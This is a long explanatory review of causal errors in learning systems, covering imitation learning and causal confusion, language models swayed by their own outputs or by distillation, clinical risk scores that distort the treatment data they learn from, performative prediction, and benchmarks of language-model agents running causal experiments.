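A related mistake occurs when the hidden variable is the player's skill. In a card game described by Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever comes next, and all other sequences lose. A model learns from players who choose at random, and they win only a quarter of the games that they start with a diamond. The model then plays by imitating the winners, two thirds of whom started with a heart. It therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the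 time, even though it would always follow a diamond with two more and win.

The model wins two thirds of its games, though it could win all of them. If it repeatedly retrains on the games it has won, the share of games it starts with a diamond rises from a third to a half, then to two thirds, then to four fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that in finite games of this sort, repeated retraining leads to the best possible play.

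### Copying the brake light

Earlier research found that imitators can also go wrong when they see everything the expert sees. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a model that learns to drive from recordings showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light reliably indicates braking in the recordings, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. When the model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model doesn't brake for pedestrians.

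Dequan Wang and colleagues compared two imitators in a realistic driving simulator. One received the car's recent path, which contains clues to the driver's previous actions, and the other did not.

| | With the recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The number of collisions varied widely, but with extra information the imitator predicted the expert better and drove worse, as one would expect if it had learned to rely on an effect of the expert's action.

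de Haan and colleagues correct the mistake by experiment. If the model has n input variables, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of variables that the expert might be responding to. They train a single network that can act on any of these sets, let it try different ones in the environment, and estimate which variables raise the reward. In two simple control tasks, this identified the right variables within tens of attempts. Another method needed about 1,500 attempts on one of them. They could also ask an expert about situations in which the different versions of the policy disagreed, but this did not work in the Atari games they tried. The method performs worse when the inputs mix several factors together, and they tested it only in simplified settings.

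*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with the common case of an imitator that repeats its previous action. Its method uses only recordings. Swamy and colleagues prove that imitators need to interact with the environment to avoid errors that build up, so they doubt that such methods can offer strong guarantees.

### Language models that read their own output

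Developers often train language-model agents first by imitation and then by trial and reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the second stage, explains why developers can't simply skip the first. Its search agent had to learn the task's format from examples before it produced anything that a reward could grade. Agents therefore start as imitators, and the second stage may or may not correct the mistakes that imitation causes.

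Recent models give weight to their own earlier output. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models answered a question, received advice and then answered again. They changed their answers 17.2% of the time when their first answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. This may be reasonable, because a first answer, like the gambler's inclination, can contain real information if it came from reasoning that is no longer available to the model.

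*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about a grid task and added one sentence. The sentence claimed that a second look at the grid showed another move to be correct, but there had been no second look. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, its preferred move switched every time. At 95% or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. The model had to choose immediately after the added sentence, so the result doesn't show whether more reasoning would have reversed the switch.

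*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) studied how models react to their own past errors. The models had a table that assigned a number to each word in a list. Each turn, they received a word and added its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors these contained, the less accurate the models were by turn 100, and larger models had the same problem. This resembles the card game, because a text full of mistakes is evidence of a careless author, and a model predicting how the text continues will predict more mistakes.

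Qwen3 models that reason before answering were not affected, even when every previous answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have led these models to produce the correct answer instead of the most likely continuation. But they also could no longer see their earlier reasoning, which Sinha and colleagues note could explain the result on its own. Removing the history helped ordinary models too, while telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from training.

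Training a model on its own output can also teach it false confidence if the teacher has information that the model lacks. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation. The student model writes an answer and states how confident it is. A copy of the same model that has seen extra material, such as the correct solution, then scores each word, and the student learns to match the copy's probabilities. The student therefore learns to be as certain as the copy without having seen the material that justifies that certainty.

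To fix this, the researchers have the student attempt each question several times and train it to state its own success rate as its confidence. The figures below are for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answering science questions.

| | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 31% | 90% |
| After distillation | 49% | 97% |
| After distillation with the repair | 50% | 38% |

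Distillation made the model more confident, but it improved accuracy even more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 59 to 48 points. Most of the overconfidence therefore existed before distillation. With the repair, the model was about 12 points underconfident. When a different version of distillation was used, the repaired model was 80% accurate and 77% confident. Measuring the success rate requires checking answers, which is easier for science questions than for many real decisions.

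Other research also suggests that a well-informed teacher can harm its student. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites studies in which such teachers made students less likely to express uncertainty, check their work or correct themselves. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) adds that matching a teacher that relies on hidden information can make long training runs unstable. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the field, a teacher's extra information is safe if the student can work it out from what it will see when deployed.

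*RAIL* (2026) directly tests whether missing information explains why imitators had performed badly in four simulated control tasks. When the researchers gave the imitators the same observations as the teacher in three of the tasks, and full camera images in the fourth, all four imitation methods matched the teacher or came close.

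## Clinical risk scores that change the treatment they were learned from

Like the imitators, clinical risk scores learn from records of experts at work. A score estimates how likely a patient is to die, fall ill or return to hospital. Because the records describe patients who were already receiving care, the score predicts what happens under the usual treatment. If a hospital uses the score to decide who gets treatment, the usual treatment changes and the assumption of stationarity fails.

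In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the project's programs learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which brought their death rate below the average.

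About 11% of the patients in one of the project's datasets died. Suppose, hypothetically, that 8% of asthmatic patients die under intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model that predicts 8% is correct as long as hospitals ignore it. If hospitals use it to decide admissions, asthmatic patients stay at home because their predicted risk is below average, and 25% of them die.

The project never used such a model to decide admissions, because the researchers could read the rule and see that it made no medical sense. The most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read. The researchers knew how to correct these for asthma, but not what similar patterns they might contain, so they used a simpler method, logistic regression. This caution seems justified, because two decades later Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer, readable model to data on 14,199 of the patients and it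 again rated asthma as protective. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, two patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care.

In a readable model, an expert can delete the asthma term or change its value by hand. Deleting it makes asthmatic patients appear to have average risk, which is still too low, and another recorded variable, such as wheezing, may partly take its place. Choosing the right value requires knowing how asthmatic patients would fare at home, and the records contain little evidence of that if hospitals nearly always admitted them.

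If a hospital had used the uncorrected model, more asthmatic patients would have died than the model predicted, so checking its accuracy could have exposed the error, but other harmful scores pass this kind of check.

### Harm that makes a score look more accurate

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre decides to keep the treatment for patients who are likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so they keep the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients it helps.

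Suppose there are 1,000 patients, half with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones. With slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months whether or not they have radiotherapy. With fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The model is trained on data from when every patient had radiotherapy, so it predicts 60% survival for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones. The centre then gives radiotherapy only to patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

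Researchers often measure a model's discrimination, its ability to rank patients, with the AUC. Here the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. With only two groups, it equals the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that occurred in patients with fast-growing ones. Both shares are 300/500 before the change. Afterwards they are 300/400 and 400/600.

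| | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Total survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has radiotherapy | 60% | 40% | 500 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours have it | 60% | 20% | 400 | 0.71 |

100 more patients die when the model is used, and its discrimination improves because the patients it ranked lower now do even worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group does worse than before. They study a setting with one yes-or-no feature, an old policy that treated everyone or no one, a new policy that depends on the feature, and an unchanged mix of patients. If the new policy treats the patients with the better outlook, and the treatment doesn't make either group worse, the model is always self-fulfilling. It is also harmful whenever the new policy withdraws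 a treatment that was working. Both results hold regardless of how accurate the model was on the old data.

A risk score's AUC can fall because the score is helping patients. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, half have a 30% risk of a heart attack, half have a 10% risk, and none take a preventive drug. Doctors then use a score to give the drug to the high-risk half, which cuts their risk to 15%. This prevents 75 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two halves now have more similar risks. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw the score. In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues study, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on who got the treatment before and who gets it now.

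| Who got the treatment before | Who gets it now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with the better outlook | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Nobody | Patients with the better outlook | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone | Patients with the worse outlook | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Nobody | Patients with the worse outlook | Harmful | Beneficial |

The other common check is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, either the treatment did not change or it has no effect on the outcome. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. This seems slightly too strong, because a centre that stopped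 radiotherapy only for patients with slow-growing tumours would spare them the side effects without changing anyone's survival.

In the example, calibration exposes the problem at first, because the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survive. But the usual response is to retrain the model. The new model predicts 20%, the centre continues to withhold radiotherapy, and the next year's data match the prediction. Calibration is now perfect and the AUC is 0.71, but as with the central bank, the centre's own policy produces the data that confirm its belief.

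A centre could also compare survival before and after the change, although other changes in care might distort the comparison. It would be more reliable to give the score to randomly chosen doctors and compare their patients with those of the other doctors. The radiotherapy example is invented, but doctors do use scores in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

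### Models that help to produce their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such feedback. In their theory, θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and D(θ) is the distribution of the data that appear once people act on the model with those parameters. In causal terms, D(θ) is the result of intervening to set the model's parameters to θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. The theory drops this assumption but keeps a kind of stationarity, in that deploying the same model twice must produce the same distribution.

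A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, such as the squared error. There are two ways to define the best model:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that the stable model itself produces.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss when each model faces the data that it would produce itself.

Retraining repeatedly fits the best model to the data that the previous model produced, and it stops changing the model only at a stable point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey, also called *Performative Prediction*, compares stable points to echo chambers because the data collected there give no reason to change the model, even if a better one exists.

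The difference can be large. Suppose 90% of a group of patients survive with intensive care and 10% without it. A hospital predicts one survival rate, θ, for the whole group and gives intensive care to a share θ of them, because it rations beds in favour of patients with good prospects. Actual survival is then 0.1 + 0.8θ. Everyone in the original records had intensive care, so the first model predicts 90%. The hospital gives intensive care to 90% of the patients, and 82% survive. The retrained model predicts 82%, so 76% survive, and after another retraining 70% survive. The process settles at 50%, where the predicted and actual rates are equal.

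| Predicted survival | Actual survival | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% (stable) | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The stable model has the highest error of any prediction between 0% and 100%, because a 50% survival rate makes individual outcomes hardest to predict. A hospital couldn't learn this from data collected at the stable point, where 50% is the best prediction. Two models are tied for performatively optimal. One predicts that everybody will survive and the other that everybody will die, and each is right about nine in ten patients. So performative optimality doesn't protect patients either, because it depends on how accurate the predictions are, not on how many patients survive.

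Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the optimal model predicts too high a probability. When a model predicts heads with probability ½ + θ, the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μ + εθ. Repeated retraining leads to a stable model with θ = μ/(1 − ε), but the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the stable model correctly predicts 64%, while the optimal model predicts 75% although the coin lands heads only 67.5% of the time. The optimal model still has a slightly lower average squared error, 0.225 instead of 0.230, because its higher prediction makes the coin land heads more often and so makes the outcome more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of reducing error steering, and distinguish it from learning, which means fitting the data as they currently are.

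Perdomo and colleagues also prove when retraining converges. The condition involves three quantities:

- ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. The shift is the earth mover's distance, the least amount of probability, times distance, that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- γ is the least strength with which the loss curves upwards as the parameters change.
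- β is the most that the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in the data.

Retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error of a single prediction, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the intensive care example ε is 0.8, so the distance to 50% shrinks by a fifth in each round. The theorem therefore guarantees that the hospital converges to the stable point, but not that this point is desirable. Stable and optimal models are close when predictions have little influence on the data, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) emphasises that they can be far apart in general.

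### Alarms that are meant to be wrong

The condition for convergence fails when people act on a threshold, because a tiny change in a prediction can then change the treatment completely. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an example that fits a simple hospital alarm. If the predicted risk θ is at most ½, staff do nothing and the harm always occurs. If it is higher, staff act and the harm never occurs. A model that predicts 0 produces data in which everyone is harmed, so the retrained model predicts 1. That model produces data in which nobody is harmed, so the next one predicts 0 again, and the cycle repeats forever. The paper notes that such jumps occur in practice. In Wisconsin's public schools, a student's chance of graduating jumps at the predicted score below which schools offer extra help.

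They prove that a suitable mixture of models is always approximately stable, no matter how people respond. In the alarm example, retraining on all the data so far, not just the latest round, moves the predictions towards ½, leaving them just above it in some rounds and at or below it in others. The mixture of these models is approximately stable, but the harm still occurs in about half of the rounds. A model that always predicted 1 would prevent every case, so its predictions would always be wrong.

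Performative effects aren't necessarily a defect, because many predictions exist to change the outcome, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) argue in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*. An intensive care alarm, for example, should prompt action that prevents what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a similar example, a hospital readmission score that triggers extra support for patients who would otherwise come back. If the predictions from such scores closely match later outcomes, it may be because nobody acted on them or because the action didn't work.

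The objection seems right, and it gives hospitals a reason to judge alarms by patients' outcomes. But it makes routine retraining more worrying. Boeken and colleagues simulated three rounds of an alarm:

1. No alarm is in use, and about half of the cases end badly.
2. The researchers train a model on the first round and deploy it. Staff act on every predicted risk above 50%, and only about 1 case in 33 ends badly.
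3. The researchers retrain the model on the second round. High-risk cases now look safe because staff had protected them, so the new model raises too few alarms, and the share of bad outcomes rises by about 47 percentage points.

Retraining therefore undoes nearly all of the benefit. Boeken and colleagues attribute this to performative bias, the difference between the risk when the system is in use and the risk without it. By the same reasoning, a fourth model trained on data from the third round would work again, and a fifth would fail.

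For an alarm, they recommend predicting the baseline risk, which is the risk if the system were not in use. They prove this is the best prediction if staff can reduce the risk to a known level but want to intervene no more than necessary. Data collected with the alarm on are not enough to work out the baseline, but a hospital can do so if it also knows what staff would have done without the alarm.

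Suppose 5% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients in a high-risk group deteriorate. With the alarm on, staff treat 90% of the group, so 9.5% deteriorate, and a model retrained in the ordinary way predicts 9.5%. If staff would have treated only 20% without the alarm, the baseline risk is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 50% = 41%. To find the 20% without switching the alarm off, the hospital can ask doctors, before showing them the prediction, what they intend to do. The calculation requires records of anything else that affects both treatment and outcome, such as signs of illness that doctors notice but the model does not use. It also requires that, among similar patients, some got the treatment and some did not.

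### Why hospitals need to record each prediction

A hospital that wants to replace its score needs to know how outcomes depend on the prediction. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, write this as E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)], the average outcome for patients with features x if the hospital sets their prediction to ŷ. They assume that the score affects outcomes only through its predictions and doesn't change the patients' features.

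If nobody recorded the predictions, a model can learn only how features related to outcomes under the old score. Suppose the outcome is some function of the features plus α times the prediction. When a new score replaces the old one, the model's average squared error rises by α² times the average squared difference between the two scores' predictions. More data from the old score would not remove this extra error.

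Recording the predictions is necessary but often not enough. Suppose the prediction is always twice a patient's feature X, and outcomes average 3X. The feature might account for all of this, or it might contribute X directly while the prediction contributes the other 2X. Both explanations fit the data equally well, but if the hospital set every prediction to zero, outcomes would average 3X under the first and X under the second. As in the clinic where age alone determined treatment, there are no similar patients with different predictions to compare.

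Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the effects can be separated:

- The predictions contain some randomness, so similar patients get different scores.
- The score is a more complicated function of the features than their direct effect on the outcome is. If the direct effect is a straight line but the score also has curves, outcomes that follow those curves reveal the effect of the score.
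- The score has only a few levels, such as "low" and "high", while the direct effect of the features is smooth. A jump in outcomes at the boundary then reveals the effect of the label.

The last two need assumptions about the direct effect that the data may not be able to confirm, so randomness is the safest of the three. All three depend on a record of what the score predicted for each patient at the time, because predictions recomputed later may differ if someone has since updated the model or corrected the patient's data.

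### Evidence from hospitals

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured how much successful treatment can distort a score's apparent accuracy. They took a published model based on health records and simulated doctors who treated more of the patients it flagged. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the measured AUC dropped sharply, although the model had not changed. In a separate simulation, raising the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points biased the score's measured sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) by about 40% and the measured share of alarms that were correct by about 65%.

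They correct the figures by estimating how many bad outcomes the alarms prevented. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients trigger an alarm. Twenty of those 100 deteriorate, and so do 10 of the other 900. The alarm appears to be correct 20% of the time and to catch 20 of 30 cases. If treatment after alarms prevented 30 more cases, the alarm was actually correct 50% of the time and caught 50 of 60. In their simulations, the corrected figures closely matched the true ones. But a hospital must know the effect of the treatment, which requires a causal analysis with no hidden confounders. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient.

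There is less evidence from scores in actual use. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) introduced MedLog, a system that records each use of a medical model with its version, inputs, outputs and, where possible, the patient's outcome. They tested it in four deployments in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam. One was in an intensive care unit in Bern, where a model called BEACON warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. MedLog collected 223,840 records on 212 patients there over 114 days.

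After an alarm, staff in Bern ordered more laboratory tests, which are among the model's inputs. In the records, BEACON's predicted risk fell as the time since a patient's last laboratory test grew from under 2 hours to over 22, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. These findings suggest a possible loop in which a patient with a low score gets fewer tests, and the lack of tests lowers the score further. Staff at the bedside could not have seen this pattern without the records.

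The logs don't show how much of the extra testing the alarms caused, because patients who trigger alarms tend to be sicker and might have had more tests anyway. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) notes that evidence on the effects of risk scores has lagged behind their adoption, and describes a way to separate the effect of an alarm from the effect of being sicker. Patients just above and just below an alarm's threshold are almost equally ill, so if staff follow the threshold strictly, a difference in their care or outcomes is probably due to the alarm. The comparison measures the effect only for patients near the threshold, not for the sickest ones.

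## Language-model agents that draw causal conclusions before testing them

Hospitals can rarely withhold a treatment just to find out what would happen without it, but an agent in a simulation can try any available action. Researchers have therefore used simulations to test whether language-model agents learn causes correctly when no variable is hidden and experiments harm nobody.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models through 3,802 such tests. Each test resembles the work of an analyst at an online company. The agent is given an outcome, Y, and a list of candidate causes, and must name the direct causes of Y and estimate the size of each effect. The variables have random strings for names, so the agent can't rely on facts it remembers.

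The agent can buy observations or experiments. For an experiment, it chooses which variables to set and two sets of values, and the simulator assigns half of the sample at random to each. An experimental row of data costs more than an observed one. Liu and colleagues base the budget on the price of a competent strategy:

B_test = 10(p + 1)c_o + min(2k, p) × (16σ²/δ²) × c_e

Here p is the number of candidates, k is the number of true causes, and c_o and c_e are the amounts of budget that one observed row and one experimental row use. The first term covers the observations used to screen the candidates. The second covers one experiment on each of up to 2k candidates, because some false candidates pass a screen based on so little data. Each experiment has 16σ²/δ² rows, typically six or seven, which is enough to detect the smallest possible effect, δ, about 80% of the time when the noise has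 variance σ². By default, the agent's budget is five times B_test.

### Total and direct effects

Suppose a shop sends reminder emails. Each email leads to two extra visits to its website, and each visit adds £3 in sales. An experiment that sends extra emails to randomly chosen customers, and leaves everything else alone, finds that each email adds £6, which is its total effect on sales. In a linear model, the total effect is the product of the coefficients along each path from cause to outcome, summed over all paths. Here there is one path, so the total effect is 2 × £3 = £6.

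A candidate cause's direct effect is the effect that remains when the experimenter holds the other candidates fixed. If the number of visits can't change, another email doesn't increase sales, so emails have no direct effect on sales. Finding this out takes a controlled experiment that changes only one candidate. In the simulator, an agent can set that candidate to +1 in one group and −1 in the other, set all other candidates to 0 in both, and halve the difference in Y between the groups.

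A shop that only wants to know whether to send more emails can use the total effect. The mistake becomes costly when something changes along the path. If the links in the emails stop working, an agent that believes emails directly cause sales will still expect £6 from each email but get nothing.

### Where the errors arose

For each wrong answer about a candidate, Liu and colleagues checked whether the agent had never experimented on that candidate, had experimented without holding the other candidates fixed, had used too few rows, or had misread good evidence. They attribute 94.5% of the errors to agents drawing conclusions before they had adequate evidence.

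The scoring method partly explains why this share is so high. An agent that never experiments on a candidate has no experimental result to misread. The method also counts a candidate as untested if the agent decided on it by regression on observations, which can be valid here because every relevant variable is recorded.

A separate comparison avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a dataset that already included an experiment on every candidate cause. The model found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when the experiments held the other candidates fixed, but in 9 of the same 15 when the experiments let the others vary and so measured total effects. With so few cases, a gap this large would arise by chance roughly 8% of the time. The model could have obtained more data, so its failures in the second group partly reflect poor judgement about the evidence it had.

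When Liu and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.6 the true causal graph and asked only for the size of each effect, it still ran no controlled experiments in any of 15 attempts.

The structure of the graph affects which mistakes agents make. Experiments without controls accounted for 44% of errors in graphs where some causes act through others, but only 1% in graphs without such indirect paths, where the total and direct effects are the same. As the number of variables rose from 6 to 18, the main change was that the agent left more candidates unsettled, an average of 8.5 instead of 4.6.

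### Some models do test properly

In a comparison of six models on the same 15 cases, two ran about ten controlled experiments per case and the other four ran at most one. A model's price tier did not reliably predict its performance. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, found exactly the right causes 93% of the time, more often than any "pro" model in the comparison.

The two weakest models settled only 2% and 5% of the candidates by experiment, but still named exactly the right causes in 13% and 33% of cases. So a correct answer is weak evidence that an agent had good grounds for it.

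Not all language models draw causal conclusions before testing them. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and recovered every set of causes in its panel. Two other models also ran controlled experiments unprompted but succeeded only 60% and 53% of the time, so controlled experiments alone don't guarantee the right answer.

The tasks are also easy for a fixed statistical procedure. Liu and colleagues wrote one that screens the candidates, runs a controlled experiment on each, and applies a significance test with a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests. At the default budget, it found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials.

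At a fifth of that budget, it succeeded in only 60 of 300. An 80% chance of detecting each cause is too low when the agent must find them all. If there are three weak causes, the chance of detecting all three is 0.8³, or 51%, and the stricter threshold lowers it further. An agent on a tight budget may be unable to determine whether each candidate is a cause, however well it plans.

### More money, smaller purchases and written instructions

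A budget 125 times larger greatly improved an agent's answers but hardly changed how it experimented.

| | Original budget | 125 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with exactly the right causes | 17% | 78% |
| Runs with at least one controlled experiment | 0% | 15% |
| Share of errors about causes the agent never tested | 90% | 0% |
| Share of errors about causes it tested without controls | 6% | 81% |

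The agent used the money to test more candidates, so most of the remaining errors involved causes it had tested badly. Only 16 errors remained at the largest budget, so the last two percentages in that column are rough.

The agent did better with four basic statistical tools and its original budget than with 125 times the budget and no tools. The tools let it learn from easily collected observations, although it still ran almost no controlled experiments. Relying on observations in this way depends on causal sufficiency. In the clinic whose records left out age, the same tools would have given a precise estimate of the wrong effect.

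Limiting how many rows the agent could buy at once raised its success rate from 21% to 64%. The share of runs with a controlled experiment rose from 22% to 73%. Liu and colleagues think the cap works because it sets a sample size that the agent fails to work out for itself. Success peaked with a cap of 7 rows, close to the 6.58 rows that an adequate experiment needed. A company copying this fix would need a rough idea of how noisy its data are, because a cap that is too low would leave every experiment inconclusive.

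A written five-step procedure also helped. Three models that had run no controlled experiments without it ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per case with it. Their success rates were then 87%, 73% and 40%, still below GPT-6 Astra's 100%. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports a similar benefit from making agents write down each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and change of belief. Agents that only planned their work never explicitly revised a belief in response to evidence.

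A simpler habit is to check a theory against data the agent already has. *A scalable environment for interactive causal discovery*, which describes the CausaLab benchmark, reports that this check raised accuracy on four-variable problems from 48% to 60%.

### Drawing too many arrows or too few

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) sets a harder task, which is to recover a whole causal graph of four to seven variables. An agent sees 15 to 50 observations and can then intervene by setting one variable at a time. It is allowed as many interventions as an ideal experimenter would need, plus at most two more. It then submits a graph and can leave lines undirected if it isn't sure which way they point.

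Deb and colleagues compared two language models with the PC algorithm followed by a simple rule. The rule intervenes on the variable with the most undirected lines and draws an arrow to each neighbour whose average shifts. They also scored random graphs. Precision is the share of submitted arrows that are right, recall is the share of true arrows found, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

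| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Mistakes per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with interventions | 66.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 9.3 |
| Random graphs | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% | 8.2 |

Deb and colleagues describe PC as under-committing, because it misses most of the true arrows but is usually right about the ones it draws. The language models over-commit by drawing arrows that the evidence doesn't support. At these rates, for a graph with nine arrows, PC would draw about four and Sonnet 4.6 about eight, and each would get roughly three right.

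In the last column, each missing, extra, reversed or undirected line counts as one mistake. The true graphs had 6.8 arrows on average, so an empty graph would have averaged 6.8 mistakes, fewer than either language model made.

A false arrow can lead an agent that acts on its graph to spend effort on something that has no effect on its goal. Missing arrows are also dangerous, because they can hide a side effect or, as with the thermostat, make a working safeguard look useless. An undirected line is safer than either if the agent treats the direction as still to be determined.

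Being able to intervene did not help the language models much. Sonnet 4.6's F1 was 36.1% without interventions and 31.7% with them, while the PC algorithm's rose from 13.6% to 42.7%. Statistical tools didn't help either. Models that had them ran more tests on the observational data, intervened less and drew fewer arrows. The tools may have helped less than in Liu and colleagues' study because observations alone can't distinguish Markov-equivalent graphs.

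These results are weak evidence about current models. Deb and colleagues tested two older models with one style of prompt, on only eight graphs at each of six difficulty levels. PC's lead over Sonnet 4.6 is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.025), but Sonnet 4.6 did better at the two levels with the least data. The test also suited PC, because the graphs had no hidden confounders and Deb and colleagues discarded any that came close to violating faithfulness.

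The graphs were also dense, which raises the scores of random guessing. In the smallest ones, five of the six possible pairs were linked, so a random arrow was right 42% of the time. With sparser graphs, the random method's F1 fell from 23.6% to 16.9%. Its precision of 35% also makes sense only if a graph with no arrows counts as perfectly precise, a convention that may inflate PC's score too.

### A proof that language models must fail

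In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) argue that the usual training methods make such failures unavoidable. They study a written task in which a model reads which variables are correlated and which are independent, then decides whether a causal claim holds in every graph that fits those relationships.

Their proof treats the model as a kernel predictor, which scores answers using a fixed measure of how similar two texts are. According to their theorem, if a right and a wrong answer have a similarity of 1 − δ, their scores can differ by at most

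Bκ√(2δ)

where B limits how much weight the predictor can put on any feature and κ limits the size of the features. With B and κ both equal to 1, this limit is 0.14 when δ is 0.01, and 0.014 when δ is 0.0001. The description of a graph with d variables has a length proportional to d², but the right and wrong answers differ by only a few words. Roy and Parbhoo conclude that the largest possible gap shrinks in proportion to 1/d, so larger graphs become impossible to judge reliably.

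The proof has a gap because the similarity measure ignores the size of each answer's features. If one answer's features were half as large as the other's but in the same proportions, δ would be zero, yet the scores could still differ. The limit holds in general only when both sets of features are equally large.

Even with that condition added, the theorem is a doubtful explanation for the failures because it assumes that training barely changes the model's internal features (the "lazy regime"). Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge that networks can leave this regime and don't prove that the obstacle would remain outside it.

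In its main example, the paper also wrongly says that the chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃ and the fork V₁ ← V₂ → V₃ are not Markov equivalent. They are equivalent, so no method could tell them apart from independences alone. The written task never requires telling such graphs apart, because two graphs with the same description have the same correct answer.

Roy and Parbhoo's remedy takes the final decision away from the model:

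1. The model proposes several candidate graphs, and a separate program gives each the same probability.
2. The program picks the most informative question of the form "would this variable change if someone set that one?"
3. The model answers yes or no.
4. The program multiplies each graph's probability by 1 − η if the graph predicted the answer and by η if it didn't, where η is the model's assumed error rate. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 and returns to step 2.

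They state that with n candidates this finds the true graph within log n / log((1 − η)/η) rounds, rounded up. For the eight candidates and η of 0.1 in their experiments, the formula gives one round. But one yes-or-no answer can't generally identify one graph among eight, and most models took 8 to 12 rounds.

The method raised the F1 of one model, GLM-5.1, from 34.2% to 93.2% on an existing test with up to six variables, so breaking up the question clearly helped. But the answers about interventions came from the same language model, not from actual interventions. If the model's answers about a real system were wrong, the program could assign high confidence to the wrong graph without ever testing it. On larger graphs, GLM-5.1 scored 83.2%, but the correct answer was always "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100%.

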